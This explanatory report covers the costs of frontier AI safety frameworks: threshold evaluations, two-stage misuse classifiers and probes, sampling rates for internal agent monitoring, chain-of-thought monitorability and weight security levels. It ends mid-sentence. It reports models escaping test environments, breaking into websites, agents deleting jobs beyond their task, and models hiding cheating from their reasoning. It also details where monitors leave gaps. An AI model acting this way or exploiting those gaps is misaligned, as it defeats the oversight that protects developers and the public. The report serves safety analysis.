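# Frontier AI safety frameworks: the cost of monitoring and security under commercial pressure

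## What is a frontier safety framework, and which of its promises cost money?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company lists the abilities that would make its models dangerous, explains how it will test for them, and names the protections it will apply when it finds them. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini) are the best known, and Meta, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon have frameworks too. The frameworks deal with rare and very large harms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the risk that a model contributes materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

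Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since made parts of them compulsory. Keeping the promises takes computing power, engineers, money and time, which the companies also need to build and sell models.

### From threshold to decision

Companies use different terms, but their frameworks work in much the same way. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections. It runs evaluations, which are tests of whether the model has reached that threshold. If the model has, or may have, the developer applies safeguards, meaning any measures that reduce the risk. Someone senior then decides whether to go ahead or wait.

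Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its threshold for chemical and biological weapons at significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and in using it. OpenAI also refers to novices, and measures the help against the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because each new model might add only a little compared with the previous year's AI, so many small increases could accumulate without any single one crossing the threshold.

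METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the companies' definitions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind asks whether a model would help actors with low or medium resources cause extra harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. Microsoft rates the risk according to the user's skill. The risk is high if a model meaningfully helps someone with a science education make a known weapon, and critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person.

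No company can test such a threshold directly, since that would mean letting novices build a weapon. OpenAI starts with automated tests of proxies, such as knowledge that a weapon-maker would need. A weak result can help to rule out the danger, but a strong one does not prove that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI then gathers slower and more expensive evidence from red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model, and from tests by outside organisations. It treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because users may later find better ways to prompt and equip it. The final decision is a judgement, and OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold because it could not rule this out.

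For a model over this threshold, Anthropic applies ASL-3, a set of protections in force since May 2025 and aimed mainly at chemical and biological misuse. Its core is a set of classifiers, smaller models or components that check the main model's inputs and outputs and flag or block dangerous material. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests, which are called false positives. A vaccine researcher may get many of these, so Anthropic can exempt trusted users. It also pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. The rest of ASL-3 protects the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the classifiers, so the protections on the product do little good if the weights are easy to steal.

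The last step is deciding whether to release the model. If OpenAI judges the remaining risk too high, it does not release the model unless it adds further protections. If it judges the risk acceptable, it records why and under what conditions that reasoning might stop holding. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. They need approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, when a major part of their case is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of other available AI systems.

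OpenAI went through the whole sequence in public in 2026, for hacking ability rather than biology. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level. At that level a model can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and extended monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent. By September 1 it had more evidence, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding.

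A developer can also use a forecast to declare a threshold met. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, roughly doubling the pace of progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors in a November 10 stock market filing that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build rather than the ones it had. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but they show how much discretion a company has in deciding what counts as "reached".

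### Origin and current versions

METR introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish similar frameworks, and four more joined later. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. None of them is Chinese. In March 2026, Williams and Freund reported the same total in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI.

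The twelve documents vary in how much they demand. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development, which is potentially the most expensive promise. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development. Anthropic was among the eight, but it dropped its pause commitment two months later.

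The main frameworks stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Developer | Framework | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, effective July 8, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, April 15, 2025; revision under way |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | May 28, 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Update of September 2026 |
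| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | On METR's list of December 2025 |

Anthropic (2026) still lists version 3.4 as current on a page it last updated on December 2. The newer of OpenAI's two documents explains how the company meets its legal duties, while the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for handling the most serious risks, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is twenty months old, which is old for this field, and most of its content dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI announced the rewrite in August. In late September, the company was still working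 on a framework for the structured safety arguments it now wants before any major training run, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

Google's update added warning tiers below its existing thresholds for weapons and for models that work against their operators. It also raised the required security level for three types of dangerous capability (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*).

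### What the promises cost

The promises fall into four groups, and the costs behave differently in each.

| Promise | Mostly one-off | Running | Running cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Building classifiers and logging systems | Computing power, staff on call, customers blocked by mistake | Usage |
| Security | Rebuilding research systems, isolating test environments | Security staff, slower research | Staff, workloads and the strength of likely attackers |
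| Evaluation | Designing tests | Expert time, outside testers, computing power, later releases | Number and ability of new models |
| Governance | Creating roles and reporting channels | Staff time, reviewers' fees | The reporting calendar |

The cost of monitoring is usually measured as compute overhead, the extra computing power a safeguard uses as a percentage of what running the model needs without it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports an overhead of roughly 20% for the system the company built that summer to watch its own models during training and testing. Detectors that use little computing power check the model's internal activity at every token, the word fragment in which a model produces text. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are slower and need more computing power. Because the detectors run on every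 token, the cost of monitoring rises with use.

Constantin (2026) called this "a fifth of the machine" in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, which overstates it because the percentage applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors. The percentage also varies a good deal between workloads. How much to monitor is therefore a cost decision. OpenAI had earlier concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin reported that nobody was monitoring that model because the company had underestimated it.

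Monitoring requires staff as well as computing power. When the system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary, OpenAI alerts its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to stop the work. A false positive inside the company therefore takes up research time rather than frustrating a customer, as it would in a product.

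Securing a model's weights costs about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion, though more data centres and more employees with access make the weights harder to protect. Most of the expense comes when a company moves to a higher standard. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed the workloads one by one to decide which could restart. OpenAI said the stricter standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

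The common scale for this kind of protection comes from RAND, a research organisation. It runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states. Anthropic recommends something close to SL4 for the whole industry once models can replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but it does not promise to reach that level alone. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of Anthropic's current policy, has argued that a standard like SL5 is not possible at present. If he is right, a company cannot yet reach SL5 just by spending more.

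Developers incur evaluation costs for each new model, however many people use it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) illustrates the labour involved. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons alone, it covers threat modelling, an assessment against the critical threshold, another against the lower tier, further standardised tests, outside testing, and a check on whether the model recognised the tests or underperformed on purpose.

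Skilled staff can be scarcer than money. Anthropic at first required a full assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements to a model. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led its teams to repeat tests when they could have been improving them. Some of this work can be automated. Anthropic used to rely heavily on bug bounties, which are cash rewards for outsiders who find a way past its classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company had met its goal of an in-house method that finds at least as much as all the bounty hunters combined. Building such a system is a one-time expense, and running it takes computing power rather than prize money.

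Governance commitments are probably the cheapest group. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk from its models and its reasons for proceeding. It also pays for an outside check of its procedures about once a year and keeps a channel for staff to report violations. An embedded evaluator, an external assessor who works within the company and has access like an employee's, would be a greater burden, mainly because of the staff attention required and the risk of leaks. Reporting can also strain a company that changes quickly. In July 2026 Anthropic allowed its Risk Reports to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that authors would not have to add last-minute changes.

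Governance can also lead to a decision to wait, which may cost more than every other item together. In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. In September Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On November 30, Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. Such a delay costs a company the revenue the model would have earned, plus any advantage rivals gain in the meantime. The company is never billed for this, and a two-week delay costs far more when a competitor is about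 to launch.

### Who pays and who benefits

The developer pays the whole cost of a safeguard, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose a safeguard costs C and prevents expected harm worth H, and the developer would bear a share s of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. Society gains when H is larger than C, but the developer gains only when s × H is larger than C. To use invented figures, a safeguard that costs $100 million and prevents $1 billion of expected harm leaves society $900 million better off. If the developer would bear 5% of the harm, it would spend $100 million to save itself $50 million, so on a narrow view of its interests it should not adopt the safeguard.

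Developers have more commercial reason to pay for some safeguards than for others. Protecting model weights also protects a company's most valuable trade secret, so a developer has its own reasons to pay for much of that security. A classifier against biological weapons mainly protects the public, and most customers who notice it are those it has blocked by mistake. Commercial pressure will probably affect this kind of safeguard the most.

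Competition makes the problem worse, since a developer that spends more or waits longer can lose business to one that does not. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. That argument suits a company that wants to keep selling, and Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". Still, Anthropic acknowledges that work on its own safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

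The company that pays for the safeguards also decides whether a model has crossed the threshold that requires them. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic cited this as one reason for rewriting its policy, since the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when doing so meant very expensive protections or even a pause. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both declared major thresholds met, so this incentive does not always prevent a declaration. But OpenAI did so within weeks of a public break-in by one of its models, and Anthropic did so under a version of its policy in which crossing a threshold no longer implied a pause.

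## What does it cost to monitor how models are used?

Anthropic has published overhead figures for two generations of the classifiers it developed to guard Claude against weapons requests. The first, in January 2025, added 23.7% to the computing power needed to serve the model. The second, a year later, adds about 1%. Most of the reduction comes from running a check that uses little computing power on everything and a more careful check on only a small share. Some also comes from ordinary engineering.

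Companies also monitor the AI agents that work for their own staff. OpenAI's 20% overhead suggests that this costs more. For much of its internal traffic, Anthropic checks only a sample.

### From request to refusal

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the newer Anthropic system, which they tested on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

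A user sends a request and Claude starts to answer. To produce each token, the model computes a large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it would normally discard. The first check reuses them. It is a linear probe, about the simplest classifier there is. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

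P(harmful) = σ(W·ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations from every layer of the model, W is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The system keeps a running average of the scores, so a single odd word does not trigger it.

If the average passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, which Anthropic made by further training Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This classifier reads the request and the answer together, because a dangerous answer can look harmless without the question. The system combines the two scores, with slightly more weight on the probe (0.55 against 0.45), and refuses if the result is too high. These checks run while Claude is writing, so the user sees text straight away, and the answer stops partway if it fails.

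The probe needs careful training because each training example has one label, harmful or harmless, for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token before the exchange is over. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one turns harmful, a standard training method would push the probe towards a 50% score for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight to the places where the probe was most confident of harm. The probe can then score the opening as harmless, and training penalises it heavily for confident mistakes on harmless exchanges. The penalty matters because one false positive in a live product cuts off the rest of the answer.

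People then review the flags the system has logged. This step can fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the biological classifiers had not run on contractors' exchanges for eleven months. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the logging of flags, so nothing reached the reviewers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of that report. Anthropic later ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding red-teaming, the model flagged 62, and Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in them. Overhead figures leave out the ongoing work of checking that the monitor is on.

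### What the first version cost

The system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) used two language models as classifiers, one for the user's input and one for Claude's output. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden topics, and had a model generate training examples from it. To cover a new threat, developers write a new list and retrain the classifiers, rather than collecting more real conversations.

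In a test with thousands of automated jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blocked 95% of them with the classifiers and 14% without. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals.

These figures and the paper's other main result are often quoted together, but they come from different systems. In the other result, people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works on nearly every dangerous question in a field. The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too strict for any company to sell. Sharma and colleagues tested the system behind these figures only with automated attacks.

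The affordable version also covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well, false positives came to about 1.74% of production traffic, more than four times the 0.38-point increase that people usually cite.

Anthropic paid $95,000 in total for the human testing, or about $20 an hour based on Sharma and colleagues' central estimate of 4,720 hours. The rate was low mostly because the company rewarded results rather than time.

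### Why two stages cost less

Suppose the first check costs c1 and runs on everything, while the second costs c2 and runs only on the share p that the first sends on. The expected overhead is then:

overhead = c1 + p × c2

If the first check costs almost nothing, and the second adds 25% to the cost of serving a request but runs on only 5% of traffic, monitoring adds 0.05 × 25%, or 1.25%, to the total serving cost. Running the second check on all traffic would add 25%.

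A two-stage system saves money because a false positive from the first check only triggers a second check. In a system with one classifier, every false positive is a refusal, so the classifier has to be accurate, which means large and expensive. The first check in a two-stage system can be crude, as long as it rarely misses a dangerous exchange, because the second check only runs on exchanges the first one flags.

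Cunningham and colleagues built the system in steps. They first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one that read the whole exchange, which was more robust but cost 50% more. They then put a smaller language model in front of it, at about a third of the main classifier's cost, and that model sent on about 10% of traffic. With the main classifier's cost set at 1, the formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43. Because the small model runs on all traffic, it accounts for 77% of this total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

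Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the small model with the probe, which sent on about 5.5% of traffic. The formula therefore gives 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving they report.

A probe needs little computation because it reuses what the main model has already computed. By one calculation, a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

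| System | Compute overhead (last generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

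The cost figures are convincing, but part of the drop from 23.7% to 1% could come from a change of model. Anthropic gives the 1% for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, which is larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model used for the 23.7% figure. The same classifier accounts for a smaller share of the cost when the model it guards is more expensive. The table avoids this problem by comparing the monitors with each other, and the newest one costs 3.5% as much as the last generation. Applied to the old 23.7%, that would be about 0.8%. The percentage would be higher on a small, cheap model.

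The improvement in false positives is less impressive than Anthropic's figure of an 87% drop suggests. That figure compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the original system's 0.38% from 2025. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the last-generation system, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Still, 0.05% is only one exchange in 2,000, measured while the system scored real traffic alongside the product from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026.

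The robustness result is good but rests on very few discoveries. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues define as an attack that gets useful answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. If they had found weaknesses at the same rate as in the previous generation, they would have found about four on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The final system is therefore probably stronger, but the test isn't conclusive. No one in this test found a universal jailbreak. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the version with the small model in front, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools.

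The share p also varies between customers. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI has also used a two-stage design, in which the first stage is a fast classifier that determines whether the content is about biology. With that design, p would be close to zero for most customers, but it could be close to 100% for a biology laboratory, and nearly every exchange would go through the full check. Refusals also vary between customers. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than its separate classifiers did, so the 0.05% average is a poor guide to how often a chemist will be refused.

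### Google's probes for hacking requests

Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These are harder to detect than requests about weapons chemistry, because attackers and defenders ask very similar questions, and both kinds resemble the questions of ordinary programmers. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that check the user's input to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

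Their two-stage system passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a full language model. The probe alone costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model for every check. When Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, they got a lower error rate than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. By the formula above, that means about 2% of requests were sent on to Flash. The error bars are wide, so the safer conclusion is that the combination was about as accurate as Flash.

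These ratios compare one monitor with another, so we can't convert them into an overhead like Anthropic's 1% without knowing how much a language-model check adds to the cost of serving Gemini. But Kramár and colleagues say that monitoring every exchange with a model as capable as the one it watches could double the cost.

The error rates show how much harder this problem is. The selected probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of harmless questions about security. Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% and 14.1%, respectively. Each missed 8.6% of plainly worded attack requests and a larger share of disguised ones. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

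Any monitor has to trade missed attacks against false positives. Kramár and colleagues count one percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic as heavily as ten points of missed attacks, which they justify by the rarity of real attacks. Suppose one request in 100,000 is a real attack (an invented figure). A monitor that wrongly flags 0.7% of the rest produces about 700 false positives for each attack, even if it catches every one. A company that blocked all these flagged requests would lose customers long before it stopped many attackers. The tolerance for false positives therefore limits how strict a monitor can be as much as the price of computing power does.

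Probes also cost money to develop. A probe trained on short prompts may work badly on very long ones, and Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training on long prompts fixed most of the problem but raised the training cost 22-fold. Kramár and colleagues got similar accuracy from redesigned probes trained only on short prompts. A developer pays this kind of cost once for each model or new design, and it does not grow with the number of users.

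### What the overhead does to profit

Gross margin is the share of the price left after paying the direct cost of providing a service. Suppose a company charges $100 for AI use that costs $40 to serve, leaving a gross margin of 60%. A 24% overhead raises the serving cost to $49.60 and cuts the margin to 50.4%, while a 1% overhead raises the cost to $40.40 and cuts the margin to 59.6%.

The effect is larger for a company with thinner margins, as these invented figures show.

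| Serving cost as a share of price | Margin without monitoring | With 1% overhead | With 24% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 59.6% | 50.4% |
| 70% | 30% | 29.3% | 13.2% |

In the second row, a 24% overhead removes more than half of the gross profit. A company that competes mainly on price would find this very hard to accept, while a 1% overhead would hardly affect its decision.

If one of the largest developers has $10 billion in annual sales and spends 40% of that on serving its models, a 24% overhead would cost $960 million a year and a 1% overhead $40 million, a difference of $920 million. Commercial pressure probably helped safety here, because it gave Anthropic a strong reason to make the monitor cheaper rather than remove it. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first system's overhead and refusals had limited its "deployment viability".

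When a company has no spare chips, a 24% computing overhead from monitoring means the same machines can serve about 19% fewer requests (1 ÷ 1.24 ≈ 0.81). The company then loses all the revenue from those requests, not just the cost of the extra computing.

All this applies to monitoring for a few narrow topics in a chat product. Each new type of misuse may need its own probe and classifier. The probes cost almost nothing, so most of the added cost would come from the second checks. If a company added four more topics, each sending a different 5% of traffic to a check that costs 25% as much as serving that traffic, the overhead would rise from 1.25% to 6.25%.

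### Watching a company's own agents

AI developers now use their own agents to write code, run experiments and help train new models. An agent with this access could do damage even without a malicious user, so developers run monitors on the agents' transcripts, which record what the agents read, wrote and did.

Most of this monitoring happens offline, after the agent has acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which a separate AI model reads the transcripts and flags suspicious ones, and people review the flagged cases and decide what to do. As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about how they do this. That leaves no public basis for comparing them with Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers.

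Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 gives unusually precise figures for monitoring coverage as of mid-July. A scaffold, in these figures, is the software that lets a model work as an agent. ai.rud.is summarises the figures as follows.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Output only | All |
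| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Each check is expensive because the monitors are versions of Claude Opus, a large model. For traffic sampled at 0.2%, full coverage would require 500 times as many checks. But such a small sample is of little use for catching rare events. If ten serious incidents occurred in that traffic, even a perfect monitor would have about a 2% chance of catching any of them. According to ai.rud.is, the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the kind of traffic it sampled at 0.2%.

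OpenAI chose much wider coverage for its coding agents. By spring 2026 it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model, and sending the more serious cases to people within 30 minutes. It also ran other monitors, including older models, over the same transcripts. A monitor built on the newest model may share the faults of the agent it is checking, but each extra monitor adds cost.

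IT Brief UK reported that over five months the system covered tens of millions of transcripts and produced about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No alerts reached the highest level. The moderate alerts averaged about 46 a week. Anthropic's pipeline, which has very different coverage, sends about 50 transcripts a week to people.

Human review is a small part of the cost at both companies. At two hours per case, 50 cases a week would occupy two or three people. But a short queue could mean that little is going wrong or that the automated filters are discarding real problems, and the published figures don't show which. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor caught everything employees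 had noticed, which is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases. GovAI wants companies to publish the share of simulated attacks that reach a reviewer, the share that the reviewer escalates, and the time this takes.

Reviewers can also be wrong. Anthropic monitors its training environments, the simulated tasks its models practise on, for flaws that reward cheating. By spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one that was flagged. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers in some cases dismissed correct flags as false positives, and the flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

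Storing the logs costs very little. At about four characters per token, a trillion tokens of text take up roughly four terabytes and fit on a single hard drive. Keeping sensitive records safe and persuading customers to accept the logging are harder. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks show up only across many requests.

Failing to log AI use can cause far bigger problems than logging it. In one case in the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted a large number of other jobs. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic learned of this from the deletion itself. The company believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm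 this. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, though its offline monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

Monitoring also had gaps during tests. OpenAI's near-complete coverage of coding agents did not extend to the model that broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic usually checked only a sample of its test transcripts, and only afterwards. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that Claude had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, three of which led to break-ins at real websites. He adds that Anthropic noticed only when OpenAI's incident prompted it to look back. He therefore doubts Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models seriously misbehaved, and the record supports him, at least for these tests.

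Both companies have since moved towards monitoring that can stop an agent before it acts. Anthropic built a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company put a similar classifier into its riskier training environments, which it had paused for several weeks, and extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents. Anthropic has not published the overhead of any of these measures.

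OpenAI's 20% is therefore the best available guide to how much computing thorough internal monitoring takes. Its detectors and AI investigators also form two stages, so if the detectors use almost no computing, p × c2 must be about 20%, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's chat classifiers. OpenAI does not give p and c2 separately. The gap may be due to the investigator's harder task. It has to work through a long series of actions and judge whether the agent had permission for them, which takes much more computing than recognising a question about nerve agents. With a 20% overhead, monitoring takes one-sixth of the computing power used for the work and its monitoring combined, which is enough for a research team to notice.

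### The price of readable reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This text, the chain of thought, is very useful to a monitor because a model's plan often appears there before the model carries it out. It stays useful only if it remains readable and reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the performance or computing power that a developer gives up to keep it that way.

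A developer can pay the tax by using a smaller model that reasons for longer in place of a larger one that reasons briefly. The two may do equally well on a task, but the smaller model produces more reasoning for a monitor to read. Suppose the large model costs $1.00 per task and the small one costs $1.15 because it uses more tokens. The tax is then 15%, and the monitoring bill also rises because the transcripts are longer.

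Developers may also forgo some training methods to keep a model's reasoning useful for monitoring. If training penalises a model for reasoning that shows it intends to cheat, the model may learn to leave the intention out of its reasoning and cheat anyway. For this reason, OpenAI and Anthropic both try to avoid grading the chain of thought, even though grading it would be a convenient way to correct bad behaviour.

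Even following the rule against grading the chain of thought takes work. Anthropic found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its training runs to break it. In April 2026 it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month to fix this and other faults, including tasks that rewarded cheating. OpenAI made the same kind of mistake with several models. It found no clear loss of readability in their chains of thought, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

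A month's freeze sets back a company in a race, but it is hard to say how much of the delay is monitorability tax, since Anthropic was repairing several things at once. A developer can also avoid this tax unnoticed more easily than it can avoid the cost of a classifier. Customers can see when a product refuses a request, but they can't easily tell whether a model's hidden reasoning has become less honest. A developer that stopped protecting that reasoning could get a cheaper or more capable model.

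## What does it cost to stop model weights from being stolen?

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without any of the developer's monitoring. Protecting the weights from criminals mostly takes staff time and causes some inconvenience, but stopping the most capable states would cost far more and would probably mean giving up much of the business of selling access to the model over the internet.

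### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) compares the cost of training a model with the cost of running a stolen one. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost nearly $200 million. Running a stolen model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy at least 200 million tokens. A thief would also need the architecture (the design of the network), but might be able to work it out from the weights. Prices have changed since 2024, but a thief still avoids the cost of training, which is the most expensive step.

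A theft is also permanent. Anthropic can retrain its classifiers when someone finds a way past them, but it cannot fix a stolen copy of the model, which the thief can train to stop refusing harmful requests. By RAND's count, a leading model of its day has already leaked for good at least once, and perhaps twice.

### RAND's five levels

After interviewing 32 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery, wiretaps and armed break-ins. Some are cheap to carry out, since a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, so RAND defined its security levels by the kind of attacker the whole system should stop.

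| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, an ordinary cloud data centre | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, strong encryption, outside security tests | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | No direct reading of the weights, two-person approval, an insider-threat programme | 2 |
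| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Output limits built into hardware, encryption of weights during use, vetting of investors | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection like that for top-secret intelligence | 8 |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. Layers are independent if each should hold even when all the others have failed.

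In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a leader of an industry effort to reach SL5 said that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, which even SL2 rules out.

RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) calls for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. A company with 5,000 employees would need 250. If each cost $500,000 a year, a figure made up for illustration, the team would cost $125 million a year, which a developer with billions in revenue can afford. The cost of SL4 is harder to estimate because, at that level, RAND doesn't trust software or general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points, so developers may have to change how they set up their data centres.

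The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The benefits are therefore least certain at the most expensive levels.

### Slowing the copy down

Model weights are very large files, and defenders can use this. If S is the size of the weights in bytes and r is the fastest rate at which data can leave the system, in bits per second, then:

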